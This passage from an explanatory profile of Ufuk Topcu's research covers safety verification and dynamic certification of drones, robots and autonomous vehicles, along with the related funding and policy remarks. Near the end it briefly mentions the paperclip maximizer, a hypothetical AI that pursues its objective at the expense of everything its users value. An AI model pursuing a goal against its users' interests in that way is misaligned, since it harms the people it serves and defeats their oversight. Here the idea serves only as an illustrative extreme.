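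The proof assumes that a certain differential equation has well-behaved solutions. The researchers supported this assumption with numerical calculations but did not prove it. To show why speed matters, they gave the example of a pilot landing a plane that has just lost a wing. However, their system has only one dimension and one unknown number, and they left open whether the calculations would remain practical with more.

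Both papers acknowledge the same Air Force grant. It is almost certainly the MURI award, since the papers come from different parts of the team that won it. According to the Oden Institute, Topcu was leading another MURI project in April 2026, on dynamic certification.

### Autonomous air cargo

A machine can also meet its technical requirements and still be unwelcome, for example because it is too noisy. Topcu and his colleagues took this into account in a project on autonomous air cargo for NASA's University Leadership Initiative. In that program, universities assemble teams and set their own research agendas for projects lasting three to four years. Topcu's team considered vehicles ranging from large unmanned aircraft crossing the country to single drones delivering packages. In The Daily Texan's *Two UT Austin teams selected for NASA's University Leadership Initiative* (2021), Topcu said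 the project would lay an algorithmic foundation for such systems.

Topcu complained in UT Austin's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles to Scale New Heights Thanks to NASA* that designers usually deal with noise, privacy and perceived risk only after the fact, which is costly and achieves little. The team proposed to build these concerns into route planning. J-P Clarke, a co-leader of the project, explained the method for noise. Planners add an imaginary hill to the map at each sensitive place, such as a school or church, high enough that an aircraft flying above it will not exceed the noise limit on the ground. Route-planning software can then treat the hill like real terrain. This lets engineers check whether a route addresses the public's complaints about noise, but somebody still has to decide how much noise is acceptable.

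UT Austin puts the award at $8 million and names Karen Willcox as the other co-leader. The money was for the whole team, which also included Purdue University, MIT, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Morgan State University and the company Cavan Solutions. An Austin Business Journal headline, which UT Austin reproduces, gives $3.8 million. The lower figure may be UT Austin's share, but this is a guess.

The project reached flight demonstrations. According to NASA's *ULI*, a review of the program's first ten years, Lincoln Laboratory combined the team's routing algorithms with others that keep aircraft a safe distance apart, and ran them on a test bed that mixed simulation with live flights of its own drones. The team identified problems in making the algorithms work together, tried solutions and evaluated overall performance. UT Austin (2026) added that the conditions were realistic and that the team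 had "validated" the algorithms. NASA's account gives no measure of how well the algorithms performed, so it supports the more modest conclusion that they ran together on real aircraft.

### Sharing control with people

In 2017, the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Topcu a CAREER award, which funds a junior professor for up to five years, for a project titled "Provably Correct Shared Control for Human-Embedded Autonomous Systems" (UT Austin, *Ufuk Topcu Wins NSF CAREER Award*, 2017). The project treated the human operator as part of the system, so that a proof would cover both the operator and the machine. One application was a helmet that reads brain signals and lets its wearer fly a drone or steer a wheelchair. The signals don't always match what the wearer wants, so the proof has to allow for misreadings. Topcu hoped that such proofs would greatly reduce the need for hardware testing.

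He continued this work in a larger NSF project, "Cognitive Autonomy for Human CPS: Turning Novices into Experts". CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machinery. Meeko Oishi of the University of New Mexico led the $5.5 million project, which funded nine faculty members at five institutions. The Oden Institute's *$5.5 million NSF Project with Topcu's Group* (2019) named Topcu as a co-principal investigator, with colleagues at Purdue and the University of Colorado Boulder. By the end, the team also included Penn State. Topcu gave the example of local people who are briefly trained to operate a group of search-and-rescue drones after a disaster.

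His group was to develop algorithms that predict trouble while a person is operating the system and explain problems in terms the person can understand. Oishi's team planned to use shielding because conventional verification requires engineers to specify possible errors in advance, and they can never list them all when people are involved. The team therefore proposed to check probabilities before operation and to monitor and shield the system while it ran. A shield still requires a model of what can go wrong, so the plan depended on the team's other main task, building models of human attention, workload and trust simple enough to compute with.

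Bowling (2026), in *Autonomy for the people*, reported that the project had ended after six years and produced 84 papers. In summer 2025, the researchers gave three demonstrations at Purdue:

- A large language model coached three volunteers as they tried to land a simulated quadrotor.
- Software inferred the workload of two people directing a drone rescue from physiological measurements, and assigned their next tasks accordingly.
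- Vibrating car seats alerted drivers to hazards they might miss.

The demonstrations showed that the algorithms could run live with people, but three volunteers are far too few to establish that the coaching turns novices into experts.

### Other military work

Topcu won a Young Investigator award from the Air Force in 2012, before he moved to Texas. White's *AFOSR Awards Grants to 48 Scientists and Engineers* lists his project as "Formal Synthesis of Software-Based Control Protocols for Fractionated, Composable Autonomous Systems". A fractionated system divides one machine's job among several cooperating modules. The Air Force chose 48 of 220 proposals and gave them a total of about $18 million, an average of about $375,000 each.

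In 2019 he joined an Air Force center of excellence on assured autonomy in contested environments, where an adversary may block or corrupt the information a machine relies on. The center, which also included the University of Florida, Duke University and the University of California, Santa Cruz, received $2 million for two years, with options to extend the grant to six years and $6 million. Topcu told UT Austin (2019) that his group would work on provably safe learning in the presence of an adversary and on protecting information critical to safety or the mission. The case for game-based methods is stronger in this setting because planning for a hostile environment is not excessively cautious when there is an adversary.

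Topcu's group has worked with the Army Research Laboratory since 2020 on robots that drive through unfamiliar off-road terrain. UT Austin's *UT Leads Defense Research in Robotics* describes two completed projects and presents Christian Ellis, a postdoctoral researcher shared by the laboratory and the Center for Autonomy, as Topcu's main partner. In one project, the researchers modeled the robot's limited sensor range and its uncertainty about what it perceives, to close the gap between what the robot detects and what its remote operator knows. In the other, they divided a task into smaller skills that a robot could learn separately and then combine. They trained the robot in a simple virtual world, evaluated it in a much more realistic simulator, and then ran the software on a physical vehicle. The Army laboratory's own autonomy simulator now includes software from both projects.

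## Dynamic certification and Topcu's public positions

A machine that keeps learning, receives software updates and moves into new places can stop matching the model behind its safety proof. If regulators approve such a machine only once, before it enters service, their approval can become outdated too. In emails that The Daily Texan reported on March 3, 2026, Topcu compared today's certification to a final exam in which a system earns approval by passing a "fixed checklist" of challenges. He had argued in Levy's *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a UT Austin news story of February 17, that certification must account for changes in both the systems and the contexts in which people use them.

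### Certifying uses and contexts

Topcu's alternative is dynamic certification, which he developed with Georgios Bakirtzis and Steven Carr, then at UT Austin, and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) proposed that designers and regulators should approve particular pairs of use and context, and keep revising the list as they learn more. For example, a drone could have permission to deliver packages over a certain suburb but not downtown.

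They also wanted certification to start much earlier. Regulators usually take a design as given and decide only where it may operate, when changing the design is already expensive. Dynamic certification begins with a formal model, which engineers can write before building any hardware or software. The model describes the system's modules, the contexts the system should handle, what counts as success in each, and the variations in the environment that the system must withstand. Engineers use the model to find conflicting requirements and choose what to test. They correct it when test results disagree with it, so it also serves as a record of what they assumed and why.

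### A drone in the suburbs and the city

The four researchers illustrated the process with a delivery drone that shares an area with a delivery robot on the ground. The drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection. If it loses the connection, it lands on the spot and stays there until the connection returns, so it could land on the robot. Because the robot may be outside the designer's control, the model has it move at random. Connections are fairly reliable in the suburb but less so in the city, where tightly packed concrete and steel buildings weaken the signal.

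Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or another closely controlled setting, before the drone is allowed to fly among the public. Most of the work is done on a computer. The designer draws the area as a grid and models it as a Markov decision process, the kind of model Fu and Topcu used at Penn, but leaves two probabilities unspecified: p₁, the chance that the drone loses its connection at any step, and p₂, the chance that a grounded drone regains it. The requirement, written in temporal logic, is that the drone must not crash before it delivers the package. For each pair of values, software computes the flight policy most likely to meet the requirement. A designer who knows little about either probability might assume that they are equal, since both depend on signal strength. Bakirtzis and colleagues calculated that, on this assumption, the drone completes its delivery without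 incident at least about 93% of the time.

In transitional testing, the designer tests the system under realistic but tightly controlled conditions, either with simulators connected to real components or at a site such as a large industrial park with little traffic. The drone may fly only at that site. Testers put it into hard situations to find out where it fails, as well as whether it meets a benchmark.

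If the tests show that p₁ and p₂ differ after all, the 93% figure no longer holds, and the designer goes back to the early phase to recompute the odds with two unknowns. The new results might lead to a rule that the drone may fly only where p₁ is at most 0.15. The current design might meet that limit in the suburb but not in the city. Fitting the drone with a more reliable radio or building more signal towers might then bring the city within the limit.

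The designer can also change how the drone flies. If the city has rooftops where the drone can land safely, the drone can wait on each roof until the way to the next is clear. In the model, this policy succeeds whatever the values of p₁ and p₂. But it might keep the drone on a roof for a very long time while the robot blocks the delivery point, so Bakirtzis and colleagues suggested adding battery charge to the model.

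Confirmatory testing is supervised deployment. The drone now works in the approved pairs, with no other restrictions, while its overseers monitor it closely and relax the monitoring only as they learn how it behaves. They check whether it is reliable and whether it does what its users want. The simulated car at Caltech that stayed close to the line between the lanes would have failed the second check. Bakirtzis and colleagues think such mismatches often appear only when untrained people start using a system.

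Dynamic certification can narrow a system's permissions as well as expand them. If new buildings raised the suburb's p₁ to 0.2, the suburb would come off the list. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, a 2024 follow-up by Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, again including Topcu and Danks, gave the example of a drone that starts with daytime flights in rural areas and earns permission for night flights or more populated places. The team wanted overseers to be able to restrict or revoke permissions when performance declines or someone identifies a new risk.

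### The comparison with drug approval

Dynamic certification is modeled on drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approves a drug for limited uses under careful oversight, and approves wider uses as monitoring and further studies show that it is safe and effective. Bakirtzis and colleagues call this an "existence proof" that dynamic certification can work. In 2024 they compared confirmatory testing to the monitoring of drugs already on the market, which detects side effects that the trials missed.

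They also wrote that regulators cannot apply the FDA's procedures directly to autonomous software, but did not explain why. One likely reason is that a drug stays chemically the same after approval, so ten years of experience with a pill is evidence about the pill sold today. A software update, however, can leave engineers with years of evidence about a version no longer in use. The FDA's record is therefore good evidence that an agency can run staged approval, but much weaker evidence for the claim dynamic certification depends on, that staged approval works for a product that changes along the way.

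### How much evidence, and at whose risk

Somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough to add a pair to the list. Bakirtzis and colleagues treat the process as successful once testing and modeling agree. But a regulator can learn from an accurate model only how large a risk is, and must still decide whether to accept it. In the drone example, a minimum success rate of 93% allows up to 7% of missions to fail, and the researchers did not say whether that would be acceptable. They acknowledged that formal methods do not show how to turn people's values and tolerance for risk into a model. In the follow-up, they admitted they had assumed that regulators or other independent experts can recognize good behavior and enforce it, although the law may be too crude or too vague for that. They warned that without much better tools for measuring uncertainty, dynamic certification could itself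 decline into a checklist.

Testers also need far more trials when the failure is rare. If p₁ were above 0.15, a drone would have less than a 5% chance of completing 19 independent trials without losing its connection, so 19 clean trials are fairly good evidence that the suburb meets the limit. To show with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million trials, testers would need about three million clean trials, more than they could run in any industrial park. The rarest failures are therefore likely to appear first in confirmatory testing, when the public is already exposed.

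Extending a guarantee to untested conditions is harder still. The drone's designer can compute the odds for any value of p₁, including values not yet seen in the field, but the calculation covers only variations that somebody thought to include. It covers a robot that moves at random, but not one that heads for the same landing spots as the drone. In 2024, Bakirtzis and colleagues described gathering information about "nearby" uses and contexts before expanding permission to them, but they left open how to measure nearness. They say that no certification process can offer infallible guarantees, and that continued testing at least gives engineers a chance to discover that a model is wrong. That is an advantage over a single exam, though in some cases engineers will discover the error only through an accident.

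Bakirtzis and colleagues argued that the explosion in the number of states, which had limited the Caltech planner, is not an issue for dynamic certification, because the model has to supply only part of the proof and can focus on behavior that leads to harm. They conceded in a footnote that partial models can hit bottlenecks too. A bigger difficulty is that engineers must know which behavior leads to harm before they can safely leave the rest out, and in an open environment they often do not know this.

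People in a drug trial agree to take part, and a doctor can tell them the known dangers, but a pedestrian on a street where a company is running a confirmatory test has usually not agreed to anything. Neither paper proposes a counterpart to consent or says who should pay for the harm. The researchers mainly reply that the early stages reduce the danger, because simulation and controlled sites should catch most problems, whereas "deploy and monitor" on its own would lead to repeated failures. They also admitted that regulation may at first be inadequate to prevent catastrophic losses and that regulators would have to learn from investigating them, which means that people near the first deployments would bear some of the harm that regulators learn from.

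David Fridovich-Keil, who leads another of the Center for Autonomy's groups, told The Daily Texan in March 2026 that "dynamic certification is hard" and that "there's a reason it's not solved yet." He thought it was still an open question what such methods could do, and that the best result of the research would be to find their limits. In the same article he called the safety of autonomous vehicles "for all intents and purposes … solved". The two remarks are compatible if he meant that today's vehicles drive safely, since that doesn't require knowing how to certify a machine that keeps changing. The newspaper also cited 51 reported traffic incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars in Austin since June 2025, six of them with minor injuries. His claim about safety can't be judged from that count without the distance driven or the cause of each incident.

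### Fires, mines and ethical decisions

Topcu now leads a project under the Defense Department's MURI program to work out the foundations of dynamic certification. The Office of Naval Research supports the work, according to the Center for Autonomy's news page. The other investigators are Elias Bareinboim of Columbia University, Matthew Bolton of the University of Virginia, Cody Fleming of Iowa State University, Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford University and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University.

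Levy describes three directions of research, and they correspond closely to the gaps in the 2022 proposal:

- **Specification and alignment:** find ways to record what designers, operators and users each expect of a safe system, and to follow those expectations as they change.
- **Verification and learning:** develop proofs that work alongside learning components, so that a system can adapt while engineers still know its margin of safety in numbers.
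- **Extrapolation and adaptation:** learn how guarantees weaken outside the conditions already tested, and how a system can respond to situations nobody foresaw.

The team is also studying how developers, regulators and operators could interact more continuously. It uses clinical trials as an analogy but does not assume any particular regulatory framework.

The researchers will explore their ideas in two settings, fighting fires aboard ships and dealing with underwater mines. Conditions in both change quickly, and mistakes have severe consequences. A fire can alter the layout of a ship while a robot is moving through it, and an underwater vehicle is often out of radio contact, so nobody can correct it from moment to moment. These settings are demanding tests of the mathematics, but they are less useful for working out what regulators owe to bystanders, because few bystanders are present and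 the Navy could set the acceptable risk for its own equipment.

In 2026 Topcu won a MURI award for the project Humans and Autonomous Machines Learning to Effectively Team (HAMLET). It is at least the third MURI project he has led, after the dynamic certification project and the 2018 project on learning in mid-flight. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research is sponsoring it for five years, and UT Austin is the lead institution. According to the Center for Autonomy, the aim is to develop rigorous ways to test and verify autonomous systems that make ethical decisions. This will go beyond most of Topcu's earlier work, because testing an ethical decision requires a standard for the right answer, and people disagree about that standard, whereas engineers can agree on whether a drone landed on a robot.

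The center's announcement does not list partner universities or a funding amount. The program's 20 awards average $7.5 million over five years, according to Department of War figures released on October 29 and reproduced in Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026). HAMLET is probably one of the 20, but its budget could be well above or below the average.

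### Interviews and policy submissions

Most of Topcu's public statements about certification date from 2026. He wrote in his emails to The Daily Texan that evaluation should keep up with both the machines and "our expectations of what 'safe' means". In the Oden Institute's profile of April 14, he said that certifiers should keep asking what they know about a system's behavior, under which conditions they know it, and how confident they are. He argued that this lets a system adapt "while maintaining accountability", but he did not say who should answer for harm caused by an approved use. He also said that the next decade would be defined by how reliably and ethically autonomous machines operate, not by their existence.

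He gave two further interviews in the fall. IEEE Spectrum featured him on September 28 in "Generative AI Gives Spacecraft the Autonomy Engineers Once Feared". According to the Center for Autonomy, he discussed how to manage the risks of giving spacecraft more autonomy as missions become faster, more complex and more numerous. On October 17 the Korean Broadcasting System, South Korea's national public broadcaster, aired a segment on dynamic certification. Its crew interviewed Topcu and filmed the center's robots. Center researchers Michal Podolinsky, Pranay Samineni and Jaehan Im also appeared.

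Topcu has contributed to federal policy only jointly with others. The Center for Autonomy's *Center of Autonomy Member Ufuk Topcu Responds to Government RFI* lists three responses from the Computing Community Consortium, on whose council he sat until 2024. One went to a working group on generative AI set up by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Another answered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's questions about AI accountability, and the third concerned a roadmap for the National Science Foundation's technology directorate. The positions in these joint responses are not necessarily his own. The same is true of *Neurosymbolic planning using natural language communication for cooperative autonomous vehicles*, an article that he, Neel Bhatt, Po-han Li, Kushagra Gupta and Fridovich-Keil published on the website Robohub on October 14, 2026.

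Bhatt, a research affiliate of the center, has spoken more directly about regulation, telling the Austin television station KXAN that the rules for autonomous vehicles must change as quickly as the technology does. Topcu's remarks to UT Austin, The Daily Texan and the Oden Institute suggest a similar view, but he did not call for a particular law or regulator in any of them.

In those remarks, Topcu spoke about vehicles, drones and robots, and gave no view on advanced general AI, meaning systems that could match or surpass people at most intellectual work. He came closest to the subject in a footnote in the 2022 paper, where he and his co-authors mention the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that pursues paperclip production at the expense of everything else. They use it as an extreme example of a system that works properly but whose measure of success differs from that of its users, and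 they do not say how likely such an AI is.
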